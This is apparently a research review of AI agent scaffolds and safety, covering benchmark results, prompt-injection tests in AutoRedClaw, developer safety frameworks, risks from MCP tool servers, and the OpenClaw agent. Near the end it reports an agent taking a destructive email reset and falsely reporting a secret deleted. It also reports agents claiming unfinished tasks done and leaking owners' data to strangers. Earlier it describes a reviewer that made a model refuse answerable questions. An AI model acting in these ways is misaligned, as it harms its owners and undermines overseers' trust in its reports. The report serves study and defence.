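The critic also had a hidden problem. It cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage does contain the answer. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls to the model fixed and varied only the instructions. With instructions to look aggressively for bias, the model replied that the answer was unknown on 31.6% of such questions, up from 9.4%, which suggests why accuracy fell. A builder who adds a reviewer to make an agent safer can therefore make it less willing to answer, even when the answer is in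 the text.

Scaffolds had a similar but smaller effect on banking compliance. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), average compliance with conduct rules ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across five scaffolds. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of those tested when a reviewer checked its work and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules. With 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold, the evidence that scaffolds affect models differently was suggestive but not conclusive.

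None of the scaffolds in Gringras's main experiment gave a model real power to act, such as email, a browser, payments or lasting memory. The ReAct loop had three simple tools, but models left them unused in about three-quarters of the recorded runs. The benchmarks measure fairly mild failings, and Gringras did not test for deception, hacking or help with weapons. The equivalence result is good evidence that wrapping a model in a loop does not, by itself, change its average answers much. It provides little or no evidence about how a model behaves when it gains new abilities, such as access to someone's email.

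### Attacks on agents that can act

The agents in AutoRedClaw could do more. They worked with files, a command line and simulated web applications, and they kept instructions and memories between sessions. Li and colleagues tested them against prompt injection, in which an agent treats text from a web page, email or file as an instruction. They ran four models in up to six scaffolds each and mainly recorded whether planted instructions ended up in the files the agent kept between sessions, and whether instructions already in those files led to a harmful action.

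The 6% and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are its rates on the first outcome. On the second, its rate ranged from 12% to 69%. GPT-5.4's rate ranged from 9% to 65% on the first outcome and from 7% to 65% on the second. OpenClaw was near the top of these ranges for most models, while SeClaw, a scaffold designed for security, had the lowest rates in nearly every case.

SeClaw was safer partly because it did less. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 50% of the ordinary tasks in the first test, compared with 76% for OpenClaw. But ZeroClaw, another security-oriented scaffold, let only 19% of the attacks through with the same model and still completed 75% of those tasks. ZeroClaw's safety also depended on the model, with 11% of attacks getting through for GPT-5.4 and 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

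Li and colleagues built the benchmark from cases that had already worked against DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw, so these rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in real use. Choosing cases this way raises the rates and probably makes OpenClaw look worse than its rivals. But it can't explain all the differences between scaffolds. Nanobot, which wasn't used to choose the cases, had almost the same average rates as OpenClaw, and both were far above SeClaw.

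### Why the safety results differ

Gringras scored what models wrote. Li and colleagues inspected the files and applications after each run to see what had changed. The scaffold's own code runs between the model's output and those changes, so it can prevent damage by blocking a dangerous tool call without changing what the model writes.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows that some scaffolds barely affect average safety scores on text questions, but that the average is a poor guide to any particular model. AutoRedClaw shows that, with the same model, an operator's choice of scaffold can change an attacker's success rate by more than 50 points. It doesn't show that the scaffold made the model itself more or less inclined to cause harm. Gringras also cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the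 choice of model did. That fits the idea that scaffolds matter more for safety once a system can act.

Neither experiment covers an agent that has broad powers and faces no attacker, as most agents ordinarily do. The evidence on such agents is less reassuring than the equivalence result. Gringras cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that safety training based on human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour when models moved from chat to agentic tasks.

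## Can developers test for scaffolds that other people will build?

A developer cannot test a scaffold that nobody has written yet, but it can estimate the most that outsiders could make its model do, act while the model is still some way short of dangerous, and test again as scaffolds improve. These methods work fairly well when a scaffold improves an ability the developer has already measured, but much less well when it lets the model do something new.

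Many large developers describe their methods in a safety framework, a published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company would then need. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, with a log of the changes.

### Getting the most out of a model

Elicitation is testers' attempt to bring out the most a model can do, using prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning. If they don't try hard enough, the model looks safer than it will be when a skilled builder uses it.

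Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required testers to assume that people might get around the model's safety training or steal its weights, and therefore to test versions without that training. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The aim was to show that, even then, the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, such as being able to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon.

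The standard required Anthropic to account only for "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It covered most people who publish scaffolds on GitHub, but not a company that spends heavily on a private system.

Choosing a scaffold for the tests is also hard. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching scaffolds on the same benchmark helped some models and hurt others, so the scaffold that worked best with last year's model may not work best with this year's. A developer would need to try several and tune each one.

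In practice, testers have missed much simpler techniques, including some that a hobbyist could have added in minutes. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

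Davidson and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers test models with the best available enhancements and still treat the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

### Leaving a margin

If a test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, the developer can add a safety margin, or buffer, by taking protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one that would be dangerous.

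Developers can allow for future scaffolds by making their tests easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in 2023. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and treated the warning level as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeds only 10% of the time is not much use to an attacker, but a scaffold that retries and checks the model's work might make it reliable.

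Anthropic's first policy also called for a sixfold buffer, measured in training compute, between current models and a threshold. This would have covered a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. But if further training had meanwhile improved the model by more than a factor of 1.2, the combined gain would have exceeded the buffer, assuming the two gains multiply.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the figure. It had found that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, and according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic replaced the figure with informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would improve the test results. This was probably more honest than a number nobody could verify, but it left outsiders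 without a figure to hold the company to.

### When to test again

A margin wears away as scaffolds improve, so a developer also has to decide when to repeat its tests. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to run a full assessment when either of two things happened:

- The model had become "notably more capable" on automated tests in risky domains, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute. This measure converts better performance by a pretrained model into the extra training compute that would have produced it.
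- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The six-month clause was meant to cover improvements that arrive without a new model. A footnote gives better prompting and agent scaffolding as examples. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effects.

Suppose that Anthropic finished a full assessment on 1 June, and that on 15 June a builder published a scaffold that improved the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A fourfold increase called for a new assessment, but the scaffold probably wouldn't have triggered one. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and a scaffold does not change the pretrained model. The six-month clause would not have applied until December. Until then, a new assessment would have depended on the Responsible Scaling Officer, the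 employee in charge of the policy, who could order one at any time.

A fivefold gain is plausible, since most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth at least that much on some benchmark. However, a gain that uses up the interval does not necessarily cross a threshold. The first assessment already had to allow for unsurprising improvements in public techniques. If its testers had used a good scaffold themselves, the builder's scaffold would also have produced less than a fivefold gain over what they measured. The clause's main weakness was that it assumed fairly steady improvement, so it suited dozens of small advances over six months better than one large advance in the second week.

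Shorter intervals have drawbacks too. Anthropic's first policy set the interval at three months, and the company found that this led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. One round still finished three days late because the teams were refining how they elicited the model's capabilities.

Anthropic replaced both triggers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new third-party scaffold does not by itself trigger either extra analysis. A regular report could take the scaffold into account, but the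 policy does not specify fresh tests for models already released. Under either version, the wait could be as long as six months, whereas Auto-GPT went from its first commit to the top of GitHub's trending list in under three weeks.

### What other developers promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four of the criteria bear directly on outside scaffolds: whether a company justifies the claim that its elicitation matches what attackers would do, what testing frequency it commits to, whether it explains how later enhancements affect its assessments, and whether it monitors outside changes in risk, such as improved scaffolding.

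| Company | Elicitation | Test frequency | Later enhancements | Outside changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
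| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No company scored above 50% for its treatment of later enhancements, and six scored zero. Microsoft made the most concrete commitment, which is to retest its models at least every six months to see how far fine-tuning and better tools have raised their abilities. OpenAI scored highest for elicitation but zero for test frequency, because it promises a hard test in its framework but doesn't say when it will repeat it.

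Developers can also weaken the wording of their frameworks. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its safety case, the argument that a model is acceptably safe, "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In the later version, it says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

These scores measure what companies put in writing, and companies may do more or less than that. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 100% for frequency appears to reflect the fourfold and six-month triggers, which it has since abandoned.

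Recent models raise another problem, because a margin is possible only while a model is clearly below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But Anthropic wrote in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which report the models' test results, that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold.

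Once a model is that close, a developer can no longer rely on its lack of skill for safety and needs safeguards that also work in other people's software. For models that needed stronger protection against misuse, Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how they would meet its standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. That is feasible for a few large partners, but not for everyone who downloads a framework.

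### Whether builders test their own agents

Builders could in principle do the testing that developers can't, since they know which tools and permissions they have added. The best evidence on whether they do is the AI Agent Index, for which Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information on each of thirty agents. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Only four agents had published safety evaluations of their own.

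The researchers looked only for information about the agent, so an empty entry doesn't mean that nobody had tested the underlying model. They also relied on public documents and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments in only four of thirty cases.

Even so, the index probably makes builders in general look better than they are. An agent qualified only if it had drawn substantial public interest, or if its developer was valued at a billion dollars or more or belonged to one of several recognised industry groups. The index also left out development frameworks, which take programming skill to set up. A hobbyist with a new scaffold has less money for safety tests than these companies and less reputation to lose.

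It is more encouraging that the agents rely on just three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The few developers of these models could learn a lot about how people use them by testing them in the thirty products, which are all publicly available.

### What the EU's code asks for

European rules push developers in this direction. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, with the Commission due to start enforcing them a year later. The Commission's powers include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them.

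*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the code's testing duties. Developers that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise the risk that testers underestimate a model or that the model deceives them. They must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. Developers may need to adapt scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning, among other things. If a company expects its model to run in coding agents with command-line access, a test of only written questions would therefore not be enough.

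The scope of the duty depends heavily on the word "expected". The duty plainly covers scaffolds that are already popular, and after 2023 no developer could call an agent that runs in a loop unexpected. It is much less clear whether the duty covers a kind of agent that first appears a month after the model's release.

The testing that the Future of Life Institute describes also tends to draw out skills a model already has. Its examples include flexible limits on the amount of text a model can use in cybersecurity tests and five attempts at questions about weapons, neither of which gives the model a new way to act.

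The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks (the Act's term for the most serious large-scale harms) through their "reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

### Known skills and new affordances

Relying on margins is easiest to justify for the dangers that frameworks mostly describe, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, because these depend on skills that developers already measure. A better scaffold raises a score that testers are tracking, and if that score has been rising fairly smoothly, they can estimate how much room to leave. Gains from several enhancements may also overlap. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each addition helps less than the one before, although they lacked the data to test this. If researchers could establish a ceiling on the total gain, developers would know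 how large a margin they needed. However, larger models often benefit more from enhancements, so a margin that was adequate for one generation may be too small for the next.

New affordances are harder to cover with a margin, because a developer cannot leave a fivefold margin below an ability, such as sending email, that a model either has or lacks. A model without tools cannot browse the web or run code, however much compute went into its training, so Davidson and colleagues concluded that the compute-equivalent gain is meaningless for such tasks.

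They give the example of a research agent that other scientists connected to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. Even if the connection taught the model no chemistry, it meant that a mistake or a malicious request could produce a chemical rather than just text. A wide margin on a chemistry exam would not have accounted for that change. Agents can also do harm when none of their skills is near a threshold, for example by deleting the wrong files or sending private documents to a stranger.

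Few frameworks provide for surprises of this kind. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, nine scored zero for commitments to look for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored 10% or less. Meta scored highest, at 75%, for adding new risks to its assessments after release, but its process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from start to finish.

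No margin can cover an affordance that developers haven't imagined, but they can imagine more affordances than this objection suggests, because builders mostly combine a few general tools. A command line, a browser, a set of passwords, a memory and a timer together allow most of what an agent can do on a computer, including using services that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. A developer that tested its model with all of these at once, under loose permissions and with no one watching, would cover far more outside scaffolds than one that tested each tool separately.

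Long-term behavior would still be hard to test this way. To find out how an agent behaves after a month of accumulating memories, testers must either run it for a month or invent the memories themselves, and the invented memories may leave out whatever would have caused problems.

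## How do open tool protocols let strangers extend agents?

If an agent supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its operator can give it a new tool without writing code or consulting the agent's builder. MCP is an open standard that sets the format of the messages a program uses to offer tools to an agent. Anyone can write such a program, called an MCP server, including people who have never seen the agents that will use it. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google now support it.

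### From separate connectors to a common stock

Without a standard, each agent needs a separate connector for each service, so M agents and N services need M × N connectors, or 2,000 for ten agents and 200 services. With a standard such as MCP, each agent needs one component that can use it and each service needs one server, so the total falls to M + N, or 210.

An eleventh agent would once have needed 200 new connectors. Now it needs one component to reach all 200 services. Somebody who writes a server for a 201st service makes that service available to all ten existing agents, including those whose builders finished testing months ago.

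The formula counts the software people have to write, not the combinations they can make with it. An operator with only 20 servers to choose from can assemble 2²⁰ different sets, more than a million, and a builder can test a handful of those.

### How a stranger's tool reaches the model

Suppose the dental practice from the earlier example takes bookings through an online service, and a stranger has written an MCP server for that service with two tools, `list_slots` and `book_slot`. The steps below follow the official Model Context Protocol overview (2026).

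The assistant's application, which contains the scaffold, is called the host. When the user adds the booking server, the host creates a separate component, called a client, to handle the connection to that server. A local server runs on the user's computer, while a remote server runs on someone else's and communicates with the client over the internet.

The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema, all written by the server's author. The host then merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. The simplest way is to put every description into the context, where a stranger's text sits alongside the builder's instructions. With hundreds or thousands of tools, this wastes tokens and makes the model perform worse, so Model Context Protocol advises client developers to load descriptions only when the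 model needs them.

When the user asks for a morning appointment, the model returns a tool call for `list_slots`, just as it would for one of the builder's own tools. The host finds the server that offers that tool, and the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the arguments. The server runs its code, and the host adds the result to the model's context. The booking service may never have appeared in the model's training data, so the model relies on the stranger's description of what the tool does.

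A tool call's permissions depend on where the server runs. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that local servers run under the user's identity and inherit access to the user's files. A server that needs to read only one folder may therefore be able to read the others. A remote server runs with its owner's permissions and often also receives an access token for the user's account on some service. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns server developers against accepting a token meant for a different service and passing it along.

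The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but doesn't require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It leaves the design of the interface to whoever builds the host.

### What people publish and what they install

Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute is the largest survey of these public tools. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned MCP servers, added entries from the Smithery directory, and extracted 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. About 4,900 public tools existed in January 2025, so the number grew 36-fold in 13 months.

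Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a website. Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools by hand and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the two main public stores for JavaScript and Python packages.

Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. It rose even more among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists were not the only cause.

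General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% included some ability to act. General-purpose servers remained at about 21% of the servers published, so the growth came from what people chose to install and would not show up in a count of new servers.

Most of this activity is programming. Software and IT servers account for 90% of server downloads, and Stein found relatively few tools for high-stakes work outside finance. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

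Stein estimates that 62% of new servers were AI-assisted by February 2026, based on traces that coding agents leave in a project, such as a co-author credit or a configuration file. The method misses AI help that nobody labelled. But it counts a server as AI-assisted on the basis of a single configuration file, so the figure does not show how much of the code AI wrote. Claude Code accounts for 69% of the AI-assisted servers, so Anthropic's product is speeding up the supply of tools that Anthropic has not tested with its models.

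The download figures have several other weaknesses:

- Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers have download data.
- Stein treated each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with thirty tools counts thirty times as much as a server with one.
- The data exclude private company tools and the ready-made connectors inside apps such as Claude.
- An installation of a browser tool reveals nothing about which websites the agent visits or what it does there.

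The rise in general-purpose tools is also less certain than the rise in action tools, because human checkers agreed with the model's labels for generality only 72% of the time. Still, the 38-point rise in action tools is too large for labelling errors alone to explain.

### Tools that change after installation

Stein recorded each server's tools only once, so the study can't show whether those tools later changed. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined this using the official public registry, where anyone can publish a server under a name. In August 2026, the registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records.

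Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, their software packages or the internet address that clients connect to, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the description or the destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
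|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different internet host | 370 | 4.2% |

Most of these changes were probably less serious than "silent" suggests. The great majority involved a rewritten description, which could mean only a corrected typo. Kraishan also thinks most of the 370 moves were routine, as when an author changes hosting companies. But people who have already installed a server get no notice when it moves, and neither they nor the registry can tell a routine move from a takeover. Across the whole registry, including servers with only one version, about 21% of servers had changed something and 1.7% had moved.

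These figures also leave out the most important changes, which are those to the tools themselves. The registry does not record tool definitions, meaning the names, descriptions and schemas the model receives. A remote server's developer can rewrite them, or the code behind them, without publishing a new version.

MCP lets a server change its list of tools over time and notify clients when it does, but only clients that have subscribed receive the notice, and delivery isn't guaranteed. A host that gets the notice typically fetches the new list and gives it to the model, even mid-conversation. If the author changes only the code behind a tool, the list may look the same.

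Suppose that a builder tests `book_slot` on Monday, and it books an appointment. On Wednesday, the server's author notices that patients keep ending up with two appointments, and changes the tool to cancel the existing appointment before booking a new one. On Friday, the agent calls the tool with the same arguments to reserve a second appointment as a backup, and the patient loses the first. This happens because the tool changed after the builder tested it, even though the model is the same and nobody attacked the system.

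Local servers are more predictable because their code changes only when the user's computer fetches a new version of the package. But a typical installation command in Stein's study requests the latest version.

Among servers that changed, the median time from first publication to first change was zero days. Many authors were probably fixing mistakes just after launch. Even a careful review on the first day could therefore describe a version that the author had already replaced.

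Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious warning. The warnings are a rough signal, since only 56% of those Kraishan checked by hand were correct. Careless maintenance may also explain both the changes and the weaknesses. The attack on MCP that researchers discuss most is hiding instructions to the model in tool descriptions. The scan found no obvious cases, although it could have missed disguised ones. A server's number of GitHub stars barely correlated with its number of warnings, so users can't safely judge a server's security by its popularity.

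Kraishan recommends that the registry keep a version history of tool definitions and require the user's consent again when the internet host changes. Until then, a client can record the host and a digital fingerprint of the package at installation, and warn the user if either changes. Package registries such as npm adopted similar protections after attacks.

### Servers on the open internet

Padilla's audit covered remote servers that anyone on the internet can contact. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 of them, and Padilla tested 414. Of the servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the standard method for giving one service limited access to a user's account on another.

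That figure overstates how many servers are unprotected, because some used fixed keys instead of OAuth and Padilla tested only servers reachable without credentials. The largest scan is a better guide. It found that 106 of 464 servers offered tools anyone could call without a credential. Some owners may have wanted this, for example to let people search public documents. Others probably did not, since Padilla found hundreds of tools across the confirmed servers that advertised the ability to run commands on the server's computer with no login.

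Padilla traces the problem to MCP's origins. Its designers had mainly local servers in mind, and the operating system already controls access to those. Remote connections came later, with OAuth as an option. A single researcher conducted the audit, and it does not cover local servers, which may be the majority.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, restarts and programmers' laptops going offline. A tester who finds a fault in a short-lived server may have nobody to report it to, and the same code can reappear at another address.

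### Nobody decides the total

Even tools that never change and work as described can be dangerous in combination. A March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) described risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". It drew on programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction on a web page, look up the user's private files and send them to the attacker. The risk of a tool that searches email therefore depends on what else the agent can do.

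The tools' authors cannot check for this combination. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the user's privacy, but it means only the host can see the full set of servers. The host's builder usually doesn't choose that set. An operator might add an email server in March, a browser in May and a messaging service in August, each for a good reason, without anyone reviewing the three together.

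A host could do some of this checking automatically. MCP lets authors label tools with properties such as read-only or destructive, and a host could use these labels to require approval for outgoing messages once an agent has read private files. But an author can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the maintainers advise builders to rely on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees. As of March, most hosts trusted any installed server, and none showed the labels in their approval prompts.

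### What a common standard makes easier

These problems are not a strong argument against having a standard. People would connect agents to other services without one, and an agent with a command line or a browser can already reach most of them. The maintainers point out that unrestricted command-line access is just as dangerous when the builder supplies it as when it comes through MCP. Narrow tools are easier to control because an operator can allow `list_slots` and block `book_slot`, whereas an agent with a browser could use the practice's website to do both.

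A public standard also lets researchers track the growth in what agents can do. Stein and Kraishan could count servers because developers publish them openly in a common format. Nobody could make a similar count of private connectors. Stein's monitoring is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which wants early signs of how agents are entering finance.

Companies can also see more of their own agents' activity. In the version of MCP released in July 2026, a request to a remote server must include the tool's name in its header, according to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). A company can therefore block one tool at a network checkpoint without interpreting the whole message.

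Shared code also helps with security fixes. The July version closed a hole that could make a client confuse one login service with another, and the official programming kits in four languages supported that version on the day it was released. Programmers and automated systems download the main kits close to half a billion times a month. With 2,000 private connectors, somebody would have had to find and fix the same flaw in each. Another proposal from Model Context Protocol addresses hosts that install local servers in one click and may run commands on the user's computer without showing them first.

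A fix still reaches only those who upgrade. The maintainers now promise that retired features will keep working for at least twelve months, which gives builders time to adapt but also keeps older designs in use.

### Who governs MCP

Anthropic no longer runs MCP alone. In December 2025, the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which the Linux Foundation set up with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions and take proposals from the public. The maintainers include staff from competing developers. The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced 97 new members.

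This arrangement makes it hard for any one developer to bend the standard to its own interests, or to slow it down out of caution. The maintainers control the format of the messages and the rules for handling them. They can make the next version safer, but they do not choose which servers an operator connects. Pausing their work would do little to slow the supply of new tools, because people can keep writing servers for the existing version.

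## What happened when OpenClaw spread?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source scaffold that runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It comes without a model, so the user connects it to Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek or a model that runs locally. The agent can then use any files, passwords and accounts on the computer. An earlier scaffold, Auto-GPT, became popular in 2023 but accomplished little. OpenClaw worked well enough for people to leave it running, which makes it the most complete example so far of a third-party scaffold in wide use.

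### Five names in ten weeks

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had spent months trying out agents with mixed results before he set up one that he could reach over WhatsApp. Gizmodo reports that he was on holiday in Marrakesh when he sent it a voice memo on impulse, without knowing whether anything would happen. The agent worked out by trial and error how to transcribe the recording, which Sharkey and colleagues would call a reachable capability, and then carried out the request.

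Steinberger published the software on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, short for WhatsApp relay. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot at the start of January. Anthropic then raised a legal challenge to that name, which sounds like Claude, and on 27 January he changed it to Moltbot. Three days later he settled on OpenClaw. He told TechCrunch that this time he got help researching trademarks and asked OpenAI for permission "just to be sure" (*OpenClaw's AI assistants are now building their own social network*).

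*Agents Unleashed* reports that OpenClaw took off only in late January, after a post on the technology news site Hacker News. By 29 January it had more than 100,000 GitHub stars and had drawn 2 million visitors in a week, according to its own launch post, whose figures the software vendor Panto repeats. It had 247,000 stars on 2 March, according to Neurohive, and 369,000 on 5 May, according to Panto. By comparison, Auto-GPT had 49,200 stars a month after its repository appeared.

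Stars are a poor measure of use, as they were for Auto-GPT. *Agents Unleashed* also mentions millions of installations, but people can install software and stop using it the same day. A better sign of use is that Mac Minis sold out because hobbyists wanted a separate machine that could run an agent day and night. Some buyers evidently also wanted to keep the agent away from their main computer.

### What OpenClaw joined together

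OpenClaw is built around a gateway, a program that runs all the time and passes text between the chat app, the model and the tools. The user types an ordinary message and gets the result in the same chat.

OpenClaw keeps the agent's character and memory in ordinary text files. `SOUL.md` describes its personality, `USER.md` describes its owner and `AGENTS.md` holds its operating instructions, and the scaffold puts all three into the context on every turn. `MEMORY.md` contains long-term notes, and each day has its own log. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of six OpenClaw agents, explains that the agent can rewrite any of these files, including its own instructions.

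By default, the scheduler sends the model a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes, which prompts it to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed phrase that the gateway discards, so the user sees nothing. The agent can also schedule jobs for set times, such as a briefing at seven every morning. Users can add skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks, and share them through a public marketplace called ClawHub.

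Model developers already offered most of these parts. Anthropic's Claude Code ran commands and edited files. Anthropic had also published tools for memory and the browser and, in October 2025, a format for shareable skills. Several commercial agents could start on a timer or a trigger. Binns (2026) therefore argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that the project felt new but wasn't.

That is fair for each part but less so for the whole system. The United Nations University pointed out that earlier open frameworks required users to write code, whereas anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw. On a personal computer, OpenClaw also had access by default to every file, credential and service on the machine. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) attributes the danger to combining untrusted inputs, autonomous action, extensibility and privileged system access in a single loop.

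An example from the project's own blog shows why people wanted this. In *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), a man messages his sibling to ask which iPad the sibling bought for their father. The sibling tells the agent to deal with it, and the agent finds the receipt in the email and sends the answer. The errand is harmless and saves a few minutes, but it requires all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

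### Twenty researchers against six agents

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues installed their six agents on isolated virtual machines and gave them accounts on the chat service Discord, email and their own storage. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line, and some had administrator rights. Twenty AI researchers tried to break them for two weeks. The study reports eleven cases in which something went wrong.

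In the first, a researcher asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash let slip to others that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Nobody had given Ash a tool for deleting email. After she pressed it, Ash proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the nuclear option, and she approved this twice. Ash then wiped its own email setup, lost access to its mail and announced that the secret was gone. The owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Ash could instead have suggested that she change the password.

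The false report is probably the most worrying part, because an owner who supervises an agent through chat mostly sees what the agent reports. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent said it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

Other agents gave away their owners' data. Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a stranger asked for the emails, it returned their full, unredacted text. In another test, a researcher told Ash that time was running out, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine. The two agents on Claude also ran commands and moved files for people who were not their owner. Other cases included impersonation of an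 owner, unsafe habits that spread from one agent to another, and a partial takeover of a system.

Five attempts failed. The agents recognised a malicious instruction that a researcher had broadcast to them, refused to help forge an email, and resisted an attempt at social engineering. One agent kept to the approved interface when a researcher tried to get it to alter data directly. When someone asked for the agents' configuration files, the agents warned each other. The eleven successful attempts and five failed ones cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail, because the researchers chose cases to show that such failures happen at all.

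The agents were also much less independent than OpenClaw's reputation suggested. They often got stuck during setup, and people had to install software for them. Heartbeats and timed jobs frequently failed to run until an update on 10 February, and even after that the agents did not use them to pursue goals unless somebody told them exactly how. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. The scaffold made long unsupervised work possible, but the models of early 2026 mostly did not do it.

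Steinberger objected to the study in a post on OpenClaw's blog. He wrote that the researchers had run the agents with administrator rights, guardrails off and no sandboxing, and had then presented the results as what ordinary users get. OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person per agent, so anyone who shares an agent with strangers also shares its tools with them.

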